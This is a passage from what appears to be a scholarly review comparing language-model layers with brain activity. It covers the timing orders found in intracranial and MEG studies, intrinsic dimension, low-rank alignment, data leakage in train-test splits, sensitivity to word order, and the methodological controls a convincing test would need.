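Words that the model predicts incorrectly provide another test, because its last layers then don't represent the word that the listener hears. If the order only reflects two successive words, it should weaken for these unpredicted words. It disappeared in the anterior STG and weakened in the temporal pole, as expected, but it barely changed in the IFG. Early layers in the IFG also peaked later for unpredicted words, significantly for nine of the first twelve. A layer that represented only the previous word shouldn't be affected much by whether the next word is a surprise.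 The IFG results are therefore the best evidence that the order involves more than a succession of words, although an incorrect prediction can share its grammar or topic with the right word.

The researchers also compared GPT-2 XL with a traditional linguistic hierarchy, using four sets of features to describe each word's phonemes, morphemes (the smallest meaningful parts of words), syntax and semantics. These features predicted brain activity less well than GPT-2 XL did, and the times when they predicted it best showed no significant order. Goldstein and colleagues conclude that language models capture the timing of comprehension better than this symbolic approach, but note that other symbolic features might do better.

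The timing comparison is weak evidence for that conclusion. With only four levels, a correlation must exceed 0.95 to be significant in a two-sided test at the 5% level. The linguistic features also describe only the current word, whereas the GPT-2 XL vectors move from the previous word towards the current one. If that movement produces the order, the linguistic features could not have produced it.

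### Layers as repeated steps in one area

If the order is real, it suggests a different relation between a text model and the cortex from the one that the cortical hierarchy implies. Goldstein and colleagues propose that a language area may work like a recurrent network, which passes its own output back through the same units:

$$h_{k+1} = f(h_k)$$

A transformer instead applies a different function at each layer:

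$$h^{(l+1)} = f_l\big(h^{(l)}\big)$$

If every $f_l$ were the same, the two equations would describe the same computation, with layers in place of time steps. As *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) explains, a network without loops can imitate a recurrent one for as many steps as it has layers. On this view, layer 40 of GPT-2 XL would correspond to a later stage of processing within the IFG than layer 10, rather than to an area further along the cortex.

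The evidence for this reading is indirect. The rear and middle parts of the IFG peaked at almost the same time on average, at 155 and 152 milliseconds, so there is no sign that one part passes its results to the other. But Goldstein and colleagues acknowledge that connections between distant areas could also produce the sequence. The IFG might receive successive results from elsewhere without computing them itself. The timing of activity can't distinguish these possibilities. A test would be to disrupt another area briefly and see whether the sequence in the IFG continues.

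Azizpour and colleagues showed that the brain's response to a word changes quickly. When they trained an encoding model on one moment after word onset and tested it on others, it worked only at nearby moments. This is consistent with the brain performing a sequence of operations, but all their vectors came from layer 8 of a 12-layer model. The relation between brain activity and even a single layer therefore changes over time, so a changing response is not by itself evidence that the brain goes through stages matching the model's layers.

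The timing also varied with anatomy, however. The layers' peak times were more spread out in the anterior STG than in the middle STG, and still more spread out in the temporal pole. Goldstein and colleagues link this to the longer timescales of higher areas, but the spread of peak times is a different measure from timescale. Lerner and colleagues measured how much earlier speech an area needs in order to respond reliably, while the spread measures how far apart in time an area's best matches with different layers are. An area could depend on a whole paragraph of earlier speech and still match every layer best at the same moment.

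Hong and colleagues analysed recordings of the same podcast and also found that areas peaked one after another. With their smallest GPT-Neo model and the best layer for each electrode, the middle STG peaked 25 milliseconds before word onset, the anterior STG 225 milliseconds after it, and the temporal pole and IFG about 350 milliseconds after it. These times hardly changed with a 20-billion-parameter model. The gap between the anterior STG and the temporal pole was only about 125 milliseconds, compared with 500 milliseconds between the first and last layers within the temporal pole. This comparison is rough because Hong and colleagues used vectors that included the current word.

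Azizpour and colleagues argue against treating a peak before word onset as evidence that the brain has already activated the coming word. They could predict brain activity up to a second before a word, but an encoding model trained on the later response to the word could predict activity only in a brief period before onset. Even that small overlap disappeared when they removed the part of the earlier activity that correlated with the later activity. Early peaks are therefore a poor basis for claiming that shallow layers correspond to a listener's predictions.

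### Twenty-two models and ten hours of speech

Raugel and colleagues looked for the same order in an independent set of recordings. Three people each listened to ten hours of Sherlock Holmes stories during MEG, and the researchers decoded nine layers of each model from all the sensors together. The correlation between layer depth and peak time was 0.99 when peak times were averaged over nine left-to-right models. Among the individual models, GPT-2 XL had the lowest correlation, at 0.85. Untrained versions of the models did not show this order. The results were similar in all three listeners.

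Llama 3.1 is not among the 22 models. The nine main ones include Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters and two versions of Llama 3.2. The other 13 are eight Pythia models, two very large models (one of them Llama 3.3), BERT, the related model RoBERTa, and wav2vec 2.0. Llama 3 is similar enough to Llama 3.1 in size and design that a completely different result for Llama 3.1 would be surprising.

The order depended strongly on the model. Among the Pythia models, which share their training data, the correlation rose from a non-significant 0.44 with 14 million parameters to 0.96 with 12 billion. It also rose with context length. BERT, RoBERTa and wav2vec 2.0, which can use input from before and after the current moment, showed no significant order, even though they matched the recordings about as well as the other models.

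Two of the nine main models, Mamba and RecurrentGemma, are recurrent, and both showed the order, so the order doesn't require a standard transformer. But this doesn't test the proposal by Goldstein and colleagues that a language area works like a recurrent network. Their proposal is about repeated processing of the same word, whereas these models carry a memory from one word to the next and still pass each word through a stack of different layers. Testing the proposal would require a model that sends each word through the same layer many times, and a comparison of each pass with the brain.

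Raugel and colleagues conclude that language models and the brain follow a similar "computational path". MEG can't show whether that path runs through several areas or through repeated steps in one. Part of the order could again arise because words follow one another. The researchers don't describe taking vectors from the previous word's position, so their vectors presumably include the current word. In deeper layers, information about the current word fades and information about the next word builds up. The listener hears the next word later, so deeper layers should match later brain activity.

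Azizpour and colleagues observed the second half of this mechanism in the same MEG recordings. Adding the next word's vector to an encoding model improved its predictions only from about 250 milliseconds after the current word began, around when the next word usually started.

This explanation fits much of what Raugel and colleagues found. Without context, a model can't predict the next word well. Larger models predict it better, and BERT and RoBERTa don't learn to predict it from earlier words alone. Raugel and colleagues tested whether predictability mattered and found correlations of 0.92 for the most expected quarter of words and 0.83 for the most surprising quarter. But they sorted the words by how predictable the current word was, while this explanation depends on how predictable the next word is.

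Deep layers may match late brain activity because they predict the next word. Consistent with this, the order in which layers matched brain activity became clearer as next-word accuracy improved with longer context. Among the eight Pythia models, however, the clarity of this order was not significantly related to accuracy, though a real relation would be easy to miss with so few models. Words that come before a pause would offer a better test. If the explanation is right, the deep layers' match to brain activity should peak later for these words, by about the length of the pause.

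### Why Llama 3.1 showed no difference in timing

Evanson and colleagues found that both layers of Llama 3.1 matched the French recordings for a long time, with no difference between them. The three studies differ in almost every respect that could matter:

| | Evanson and colleagues | Goldstein and colleagues | Raugel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | Intracranial, 0.05–20 Hz | Intracranial, 70–200 Hz | MEG, 0.1–20 Hz |
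| Listeners | 46 children and adults, 40 minutes each on average | 9 patients, 30 minutes each | 3 adults, 10 hours each |
| Layers | 2 | All | 9 |
| Context | Not stated | Up to 1,023 words | 50 words in most analyses |
| Pooling | All electrodes in a patient | Electrodes in one area | All sensors |
| Timing measure | How long the match lasts | When it peaks | Middle of the peak period |

Context length is the only one of these differences that anyone has tested on its own. Raugel and colleagues showed that the order disappears when the model receives one word at a time. If Evanson and colleagues used very short contexts, that could explain their result, but passages of 50 words or more should have been enough.

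Signal frequency is a less likely explanation, because Raugel and colleagues found an order in almost the same slow range. Their result leaves the question open for electrodes inside the brain, which record activity from much smaller areas than MEG sensors do. Kazemian and colleagues compared intracranial activity below 20 Hz with Llama 3, and their recordings could help answer it. However, they reported only the best layer for each electrode, so nobody has yet used these recordings to compare layer depth with timing.

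Slow signals may still contain too little context for the deep layer to add much. *Deep LLM layers expose passage-level context in EEG during silent reading* finds that scalp recordings are consistent with a response that reflects the word's identity and, more weakly, its context. This could help explain why the deep layer of Llama 3.1 didn't improve the predictions. It helps less in explaining the timing, because Raugel and colleagues found an order even with slow signals.

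Testing only two layers should be less of a problem for timing than for layer gain, where the two depths could miss a peak between them. If peak times increase steadily with depth, they differ most between layers near opposite ends of the network, and depths of 0.1 and 0.8 are far enough apart for this comparison. With the spread that Goldstein and colleagues found in the IFG, the two layers would peak roughly 175 to 230 milliseconds apart, or about four samples in the French recordings. More layers would help mainly if the true difference were much smaller, because a regular trend across nine layers is easier to detect than a small gap between two.

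Pooling the electrodes could hide a difference of that size. A decoder that uses all of a patient's electrodes relies most on the informative ones, and in the French recordings the linguistic features predicted activity best in the STG. Goldstein and colleagues found no order in the middle STG. Raugel and colleagues also combined signals from the whole head and still found an order, but they had about 15 times as much data per listener. Decoding the two Llama layers separately in the STG, IFG and temporal pole would test this explanation on the existing French recordings.

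The listeners' ages could also matter, since the French recordings include young children. The amount of data is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Goldstein and colleagues found their order with half an hour of listening, although they used only electrodes that had already responded to words. The choice of words matters little, since Raugel and colleagues found the order both for all words and for nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs alone.

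The most likely explanation is that the studies measured different things. Evanson and colleagues compared how long each of the two layers matched the brain, not when the match peaked. Two matches can both last two seconds and still peak 200 milliseconds apart.

The results for wav2vec 2.0 support this explanation. Evanson and colleagues found a timing difference for wav2vec 2.0 and none for Llama 3.1, while Raugel and colleagues found an order for Llama 3 and no significant one for wav2vec 2.0. Lower sensitivity in the French recordings should have hidden both effects. The reversal is easier to explain if depth in wav2vec 2.0 mainly changes how long a match lasts, and depth in Llama mainly changes when it peaks. Evanson and colleagues could check this by comparing the peak times of the decoding curves they already have.

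## Other reasons why a layer can predict a brain area

The link between layer depth and timing may come partly from the models' training to predict the next word. Martin Schrimpf and colleagues give prediction a much larger role. In 2021, they compared 43 language models and found that those better at predicting the next word also had higher brain scores, which they took as evidence that prediction shapes human comprehension. On that view, a layer matches a brain area because the model and the brain share a task. Other explanations require no shared task, and some require almost no language processing.

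### Features that serve many purposes

Richard Antonello and Alexander Huth argue that language models predict brain activity because they learn features of language that are useful for many purposes. Tracking the topic, the grammar of the unfinished sentence and what each pronoun refers to helps a model predict the next word. A listener needs much the same information to understand the sentence, whether or not they are predicting the next word. A linear regression can then predict brain activity from the model even if the brain and the model use the information differently.

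The layers of a single model offer a good test because they share the same training text and task. Cheng and colleagues trained a readout from each layer to the vocabulary and measured the layer's surprisal, the penalty $-\log p$ for the actual next token. In all six text models, surprisal fell steadily up to the last layer, but brain scores peaked at earlier layers. In the fMRI data, surprisal did not help explain a layer's score once the researchers accounted for the complexity of its activations (p = 0.99). In the intracranial data, it had a small effect in the wrong direction, since layers that were worse at prediction scored slightly higher.

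*From Language to Cognition* (AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern when it followed models of eight sizes through training. Brain scores rose as next-word prediction improved, up to about 2 billion tokens, but the link weakened as training continued towards 300 billion.

The brain may still predict words. The last layer of a text model mostly represents the next word, while much of the brain's response presumably concerns words the listener has already heard. A middle layer could therefore match the brain best even if the brain is always predicting. The evidence counts only against next-word prediction as the main reason for high brain scores. *Computational Language Modeling and the Promise of In Silico Experimentation* describes the underlying mistake: a model that closely resembles the brain should predict its activity, but predicting that activity doesn't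 establish a resemblance.

Feature discovery is compatible with an order across areas. Any system that gets from sound to meaning has to work out some things before others, so two very different systems could pass through similar stages. The order would then reflect language as much as it reflects brains and networks.

### Abstraction and intrinsic dimension

A more specific account is that a layer predicts the brain well when its features are abstract, meaning that they can't be read directly from the text. Cheng and Antonello (2024), in *Evidence from fMRI Supports a Two-Phase Abstraction Process in Language Models*, measured abstractness indirectly, through intrinsic dimension. A rolled-up sheet of paper occupies three dimensions, but its intrinsic dimension is two, because two coordinates are enough to locate any point on it. Similarly, a layer with thousands of numbers per word may produce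 vectors that lie close to a curved surface with far fewer dimensions.

One can estimate the dimension from the distances between vectors. In $d$ dimensions, the number of neighbours within a distance $r$ grows roughly as $r^d$. If $r_k$ is the distance from a vector to its $k$-th nearest neighbour, then

$$I_d \approx \frac{\ln 2}{\ln\,(r_{2k}/r_k)}$$

The dimension is about 10 if the twentieth neighbour is 7% further away than the tenth, and about 20 if it is 3.5% further away. Cheng and Antonello used a more exact version of this estimate on 10,000 random 20-word passages unrelated to the stories used in the scanner, so the result describes the layer in general and not its response to a particular story.

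Intrinsic dimension and brain score rose and fell together across the layers of their four text models, with correlations from 0.85 to 0.96. Cheng and colleagues later extended the comparison to more models, including speech models. The table gives rank correlations across each model's layers.

| Model | fMRI | Intracranial |
|---|---|---|
| OPT, three sizes | 0.82 to 0.90 | 0.82 to 0.97 |
| Pythia, 160 million parameters | 0.33 | 0.83 |
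| Pythia, two larger sizes | 0.91 and 0.94 | 0.88 |
| WavLM, base version | -0.14 | 0.21 |
| WavLM, large version | 0.90 | 0.42 |
| Whisper, large version | 0.97 | 0.64 |

A high correlation between dimension and fMRI score across layers is weaker evidence than it looks, because both tend to peak in the middle of the network, and any two curves that peak in roughly the same place will correlate. The evidence from training is stronger. In the largest Pythia model, the peak in dimension moved between layers during training before settling at layer 13, where the fMRI score also peaked, and a fixed property of the architecture could not produce that movement.

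But high dimension doesn't cause high scores. Cheng and colleagues also gave each word a random vector and passed it through random wave functions to produce high-dimensional features that contained no linguistic information. These features' scores levelled off at about 0.04, while the best layers of real models scored above 0.1 with a lower dimension. The researchers treat high dimension as a symptom of rich features, and attribute the match to the features themselves.

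They also fine-tuned layer 9 of the base WavLM to predict fMRI recordings, which increased its brain score, its information about meaning and its intrinsic dimension. This is evidence that the three go together, but it doesn't show that abstraction raises the brain score, because the model was trained to predict the brain. To show that, one would have to increase abstraction by some other means and then measure the score.

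The exception in the table, the base WavLM, is similar in size and design to the wav2vec 2.0 that Evanson and colleagues used. Its scores came mainly from low-level similarity to auditory cortex, which is a further reason to doubt that the gain from wav2vec 2.0's deep layer reflects word meaning.

The account also predicts a shallow hierarchy. In OPT with 1.3 billion parameters, prediction scores followed intrinsic dimension across layers in most of the well-predicted voxels, and the exceptions were near primary auditory cortex. If middle layers are the best match for nearly all language areas, the hierarchy has only one step, from auditory cortex to the other language areas.

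Yang and colleagues found no link between intrinsic dimension and brain score. In their multilingual BERT, intrinsic dimension peaked at layer 10 of 12, and brain scores followed a different curve from it in all three languages. They describe the brain-score curve as U-shaped but also refer to the "superior predictive performance of the middle layers", which would make it an inverted U.

The two results are hard to compare because Yang and colleagues used a model that reads in both directions, a different estimator, and vectors from the story itself. More importantly, their brain scores barely changed from layer to layer, so there was little variation for intrinsic dimension to explain. Their study shows that the link is not universal, but it doesn't refute the link in the left-to-right models where Cheng and colleagues found it.

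### A few dozen useful directions

Intrinsic dimension describes a whole layer, but a regression may use only a small part of it. Paris and Finn (2026) measured the size of that part in *A Low-Rank Space Captures Linear Alignment Between LLM and Human Neural Activity*. They used electrocorticography recorded during a podcast, stereotactic EEG recorded during the film *Cars 2*, and fMRI recorded during spoken stories. The text models included GPT-2, Llama 3 and an untrained GPT-2, each at five depths.

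Their method, reduced-rank regression, starts with an ordinary encoding model that predicts all the electrodes or voxels together. If $X$ contains the layer's activations and $W$ the fitted weights, the predictions are $\hat Y = XW$. The next step finds the $k$ patterns across electrodes, $V_k$, that account for most of the variation in $\hat Y$, and traces them back to the layer:

$$A_k = W V_k$$

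The columns of $A_k$ are the $k$ directions in the layer that matter most for predicting brain activity. Paris and Finn kept only those directions, fitted a new encoding model and tested it on held-out data. They then looked for the smallest $k$ that gave at least 99% of the best score, for both well and poorly predicted electrodes.

Predicting brain activity took only 1% to 3% of the layer's dimensions. In the podcast recordings, the reduced model used 20 directions on average and often predicted better than the full layer because it dropped features that added only noise. Directions learned from some participants also worked for a new participant and, less well, across datasets.

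So two layers can differ in almost every direction and still have the same brain score, because the regression does not use most of what a comparison of whole layers measures. That would explain why the layers in Yang and colleagues' model were less alike the farther apart they were, while their scores stayed flat.

Paris and Finn analysed each layer separately, so it is still unknown whether the useful directions are the same at every depth. Since each transformer layer adds to the vectors it receives, directions learned from layer 3 of Llama 3 could be applied to layer 26. If layer 26 predicted the brain as well with those directions as with its own, it would make little sense to assign the two layers to different stages of the cortex.

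The finding also casts doubt on the common shortcut of keeping only a small number of principal components. Principal component analysis generally needed hundreds of components to do what reduced-rank regression did with tens, so the 50 components that Evanson and colleagues kept may well have left out information that predicts brain activity.

The small number may reflect the recordings more than the models. Half an hour of noisy data may be enough to distinguish only a few dozen patterns, even if the brain has many more. Paris and Finn don't resolve this question. But the low number doesn't mean that the match arises only by chance from having thousands of features to choose from. *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* (Parra, 2026) found that correlations between models and fMRI recordings remained after the number of dimensions was reduced.

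The information in the directions gives less support to the idea of shared computation. Compared with the same number of principal components, the directions carried more information about a word's position in its sentence and GPT-2's uncertainty about the next word. They also carried more information about the loudness of the speech, although the models received only text. Some feature of the words must vary with loudness, and the regression uses it because listeners' brains respond to sound.

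The information that mattered most for prediction also depended on the type of recording. It was similar for the two intracranial datasets (r = 0.70), but neither resembled the fMRI data (r = -0.11 and -0.12). Different parts of the same layer may therefore predict intracranial and fMRI recordings. This could help explain why intracranial studies of text models found an order across areas and fMRI studies mostly did not.

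### When test data leak into training

All of these accounts depend on the brain scores being sound. Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains can emerge*, found that some influential brain scores are not sound. They reanalysed the three datasets that Schrimpf and colleagues used: fMRI from 10 people reading short passages, electrocorticography from 5 people reading sentences, and fMRI from 5 people listening to stories.

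A layer can also predict a brain area well because of how researchers divide the data. Neighbouring responses resemble each other, partly for reasons unrelated to language. A shuffled split can put the second sentence of a passage in the training data and the third in the test data, so a regression can predict the test responses well just by learning which passage a sentence belongs to. Testing on an unbroken segment, such as a whole passage, prevents this.

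To show how much the choice of split matters, Hadidi and colleagues built a model that contains no language. It assigns similar vectors to neighbouring moments in a passage and unrelated vectors to different passages. With shuffled splits, it predicted brain activity about as well as GPT-2 XL or better in all three datasets. With unbroken segments, it necessarily scored zero, while GPT-2 XL's score fell but stayed above zero.

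Shuffled splits also changed which layers of GPT-2 XL best predicted the passage-reading data. The early and late layers scored highest with shuffled splits, whereas the middle layers scored highest with unbroken segments. Across the 48 layers, the two sets of scores correlated at between -0.60 and -0.86, depending on how the researchers combined the vectors of a sentence's tokens. A faulty split can therefore reverse the pattern of scores across layers, which is worse for a study of hierarchy than inflating all the scores equally.

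When Hadidi and colleagues used unbroken segments and left out the models that ignore context, the link between next-word prediction and brain scores was no longer significant in any of the three datasets. They limit this conclusion to those datasets and note that studies with longer stories and more data often find a link.

Most studies of continuous stories avoid shuffled splits. Hadidi and colleagues reviewed 28 studies on other datasets and found only one that used them, by Mischler and colleagues. That study is also one of the few to report a spatial order for text models. Shuffling distorted results less in the electrode data that Hadidi and colleagues reanalysed than in the fMRI data, so the order may well be real. But until someone repeats the analysis with unbroken segments, the study is weaker evidence for that order than it seemed.

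### Position, word rate and single words

Even with a proper train-test split, a model can score well for simple reasons. Brain activity may ramp up over the course of a sentence or at the start of a story, and it rises when a speaker says more words during a scan. A network's activations contain information about both position and word rate.

Hadidi and colleagues therefore built a baseline from position and word rate alone. For the passages, they added fixed word vectors from GloVe, a method similar to FastText. They calculated what share of GPT-2 XL's success the baseline could account for, using the formula that Shimizu and colleagues applied to speech models. The middle column of the table gives this share for the model without language under shuffled splits.

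| Recordings | Model without language, shuffled splits | Simple baseline, unbroken segments |
|---|---|---|
| Reading passages, fMRI | Over 80% | Over 85% |
| Reading sentences, electrodes | Over 50% | Over 80% |
| Listening to stories, fMRI | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |

Adding GPT-2 XL to the baseline significantly improved the predictions in only 3.4% of voxels for the passages and 4.7% of electrodes for the sentences. It helped in none of the regions for the stories. The main findings held for three other models, including one from the Llama family.

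The same group had reached a similar conclusion in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain* (2024). Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues found that sentence length, sentence position and static word vectors, computed after replacing pronouns with the nouns they stood for, explained most of the score. Word senses and sentence structure explained a little more.

There are several reasons to interpret these numbers cautiously. For the passages, the baseline includes word meaning, which researchers would count as part of language rather than a confound like word rate. In the sentence data, activity at many electrodes rises as the reader builds up the meaning, and a regression can't separate this from an effect of word position. The datasets are also small, which puts a model with thousands of features at a disadvantage. The story data are the least informative, because GPT-2 XL explained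 so little there that a share of that amount means very little.

Position and word rate are a problem for the order claim especially when they are easier to read from some layers than from others. The table gives an example from Paris and Finn's data, showing how many electrodes or voxels each layer of GPT-2 predicted significantly in the podcast and fMRI recordings.

| Depth | Electrodes, trained | Electrodes, untrained | Voxels, trained | Voxels, untrained |
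|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 275 | 350 | 296,089 | 144,979 |
| 25% | 435 | 197 | 342,502 | 316,842 |
| 50% | 467 | 128 | 334,932 | 307,353 |
| 75% | 535 | 127 | 343,213 | 294,695 |
| 100% | 541 | 90 | 317,423 | 284,196 |

For the electrodes, depth helps the trained network but hurts the untrained one, so the advantage of deep layers must come from learning. In the fMRI data, however, the untrained network also has a depth effect, with the number of voxels more than doubling between the input and the first quarter of the network. Random attention mixes earlier words into each vector, which presumably makes the activations change more slowly, like the blood signal. In an fMRI study that compared layer 0 with a deeper layer, this effect could look like a benefit of learned context. The table counts voxels but doesn't show how well each layer predicted them, so the trained network could still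 be far more accurate.

Simple features might also explain part of the gain that Evanson and colleagues found for wav2vec 2.0. A deep layer could carry information that a shallow layer lacks about the pace of speech or the pauses between phrases. Adding word rate, loudness and sentence position to the regression would show how much of the gain remains.

### Who did what to whom

A model can predict brain activity and still organise meaning differently from the brain. In *Large language models poorly capture how word order shapes representations*, Fodor, Murawski and Suzuki (2026) tested this with sentences that use the same words but differ in meaning, such as "The cameraman brought the equipment to the director" and "The director brought the cameraman to the equipment". Thirty people read 108 such sentences in a powerful fMRI scanner.

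The researchers used representational similarity analysis instead of fitting an encoding model. They tested whether pairs of sentences that evoke similar brain responses also have similar representations in the model. Tuckute and colleagues made the same kind of pairwise comparison with sounds.

Over all 5,778 pairs, every type of model correlated with the brain to some degree. Transformers did no better than a plain average of static word vectors, because the sentences in most pairs use different words. The 918 pairs with shared vocabulary are more informative, and the table gives their correlations in the language network.

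| Model | Correlation with the brain |
|---|---|
| Average of static word vectors | -0.204 |
| Transformers (average of five) | -0.045 |
| Graph of the sentence's meaning | 0.047 |
| Separate vector for each role, such as agent or recipient | 0.070 |

A negative correlation means that sentences are similar in the model when the brain's responses to them differ. Transformers are somewhat sensitive to word order, but on this measure far less than the brain is.

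Deeper layers of Llama 3 hardly matched the brain any better. The first two layers behaved like the average of word vectors, and the next two agreed slightly with the brain, apparently because of sentence length and visual appearance. From layer 4 onwards, the correlations were negative and nearly constant. All parts of the language network showed the same pattern, so there was no sign that later areas match deeper layers in how they represent sentence structure.

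Fodor and colleagues stress that transformers do have information about roles. When they prompted GPT-4 to rate how similar two sentences were, its ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.838. The role information may lie in a few directions that have little effect on the overall similarity of two vectors. An encoding model can give those directions a large weight, whereas representational similarity analysis treats all directions alike. The result is therefore compatible with high brain scores, and it fits Paris and Finn's finding that the directions useful for prediction are not the dominant ones.

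Puzzlingly, people's ratings of how similar the sentences were had almost no correlation with the brain data for these pairs. The activity patterns may therefore reflect something besides sentence meaning, and a correlation of 0.070 is modest evidence that one model is brain-like. The evidence that the models differ is stronger than the evidence that any of them is brain-like.

*Only Brains Align with Brains* (Höfling, 2026) reports a similar split in vision research. Models that predicted a given visual area equally well differed sharply in how well they reproduced the pattern of relations between areas.

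### What a convincing test would include

Each rival explanation can be checked with a control. The table lists example studies for each control, including some that were not designed to match layers with brain areas.

| Control | What it guards against | Studies that used it |
|---|---|---|
| Every layer | Missing a peak between two chosen layers | Millet, Kumar, Hong, Goldstein, Yang, Cheng and their colleagues |
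| Untrained network | A match that comes from the architecture or the pace of speech | Millet, Evanson, Raugel and their colleagues; Paris and Finn |
| Weights shuffled within each layer | An order that doesn't depend on what the network learned | Tuckute and colleagues |
| Unbroken test segments | Leakage between neighbouring moments | Evanson, Yang, Hadidi and their colleagues; Paris and Finn |
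| Unique variance | Information that another layer or a simple feature also supplies | Evanson and colleagues (deep layer only), Yang and colleagues (layers 0 and 12), Shimizu and colleagues |
| Several groups and languages | An order peculiar to one sample or story | Millet, Li, Yang and their colleagues |
| Intervention on the model | A correlation with no causal link | Cheng and colleagues |

No study has combined all of these checks. Millet and colleagues come close for speech models. They tested every layer, untrained networks and three languages, but their evidence for an order is a map of which layer best predicts each brain area. Yang and colleagues come closest for text models, but they didn't test an untrained network and their scores were very low.

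In *A shared meaning component across languages in the human brain*, de Varda, Malik-Moraleda and colleagues (2026) fitted encoding models on some languages and used them to predict activity in the language network of people who spoke others, covering 21 languages in all. Similar data could show whether the layer that best predicts an area stays the same across languages. That test, too, would need to control for word rate and position, since both could carry over between languages.

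Interventions bear most directly on whether a layer and a brain area share a computation, but they are the least developed control. *No country for old linguists* (Murphy, 2026) argues that a match can narrow down the possible mechanisms but can't identify one by itself. It replies to Nastase and colleagues, who see language models as possible mechanistic models of language because both brains and models use distributed, context-sensitive representations. *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms* (Toneva, 2026) proposes that neuroscientists should perturb models as biologists perturb laboratory animals.

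*Divergences between Language Models and Human Brains* reports that fine-tuning GPT-2 XL on texts about social situations and physical common sense improved its match to brain activity. In *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, Merlin and Toneva (2026) instead trained models to predict brain activity poorly while still modelling language well. They found that these models did substantially worse on other language tasks than matched models that had kept their brain alignment. The models had therefore lost something that was useful for understanding language but that they didn't need for predicting words.

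These experiments test the match between models and the brain in general, and don't show that a particular layer corresponds to a particular area. To test that, researchers could remove one kind of information, such as who did what to whom, from the activations at one layer and run the later layers on the result. If a deep layer actually corresponds to the inferior frontal gyrus, its prediction score should fall there and stay the same in Heschl's gyrus. Removing acoustic detail from a shallow layer of a speech model should lower that layer's score in Heschl's gyrus first.
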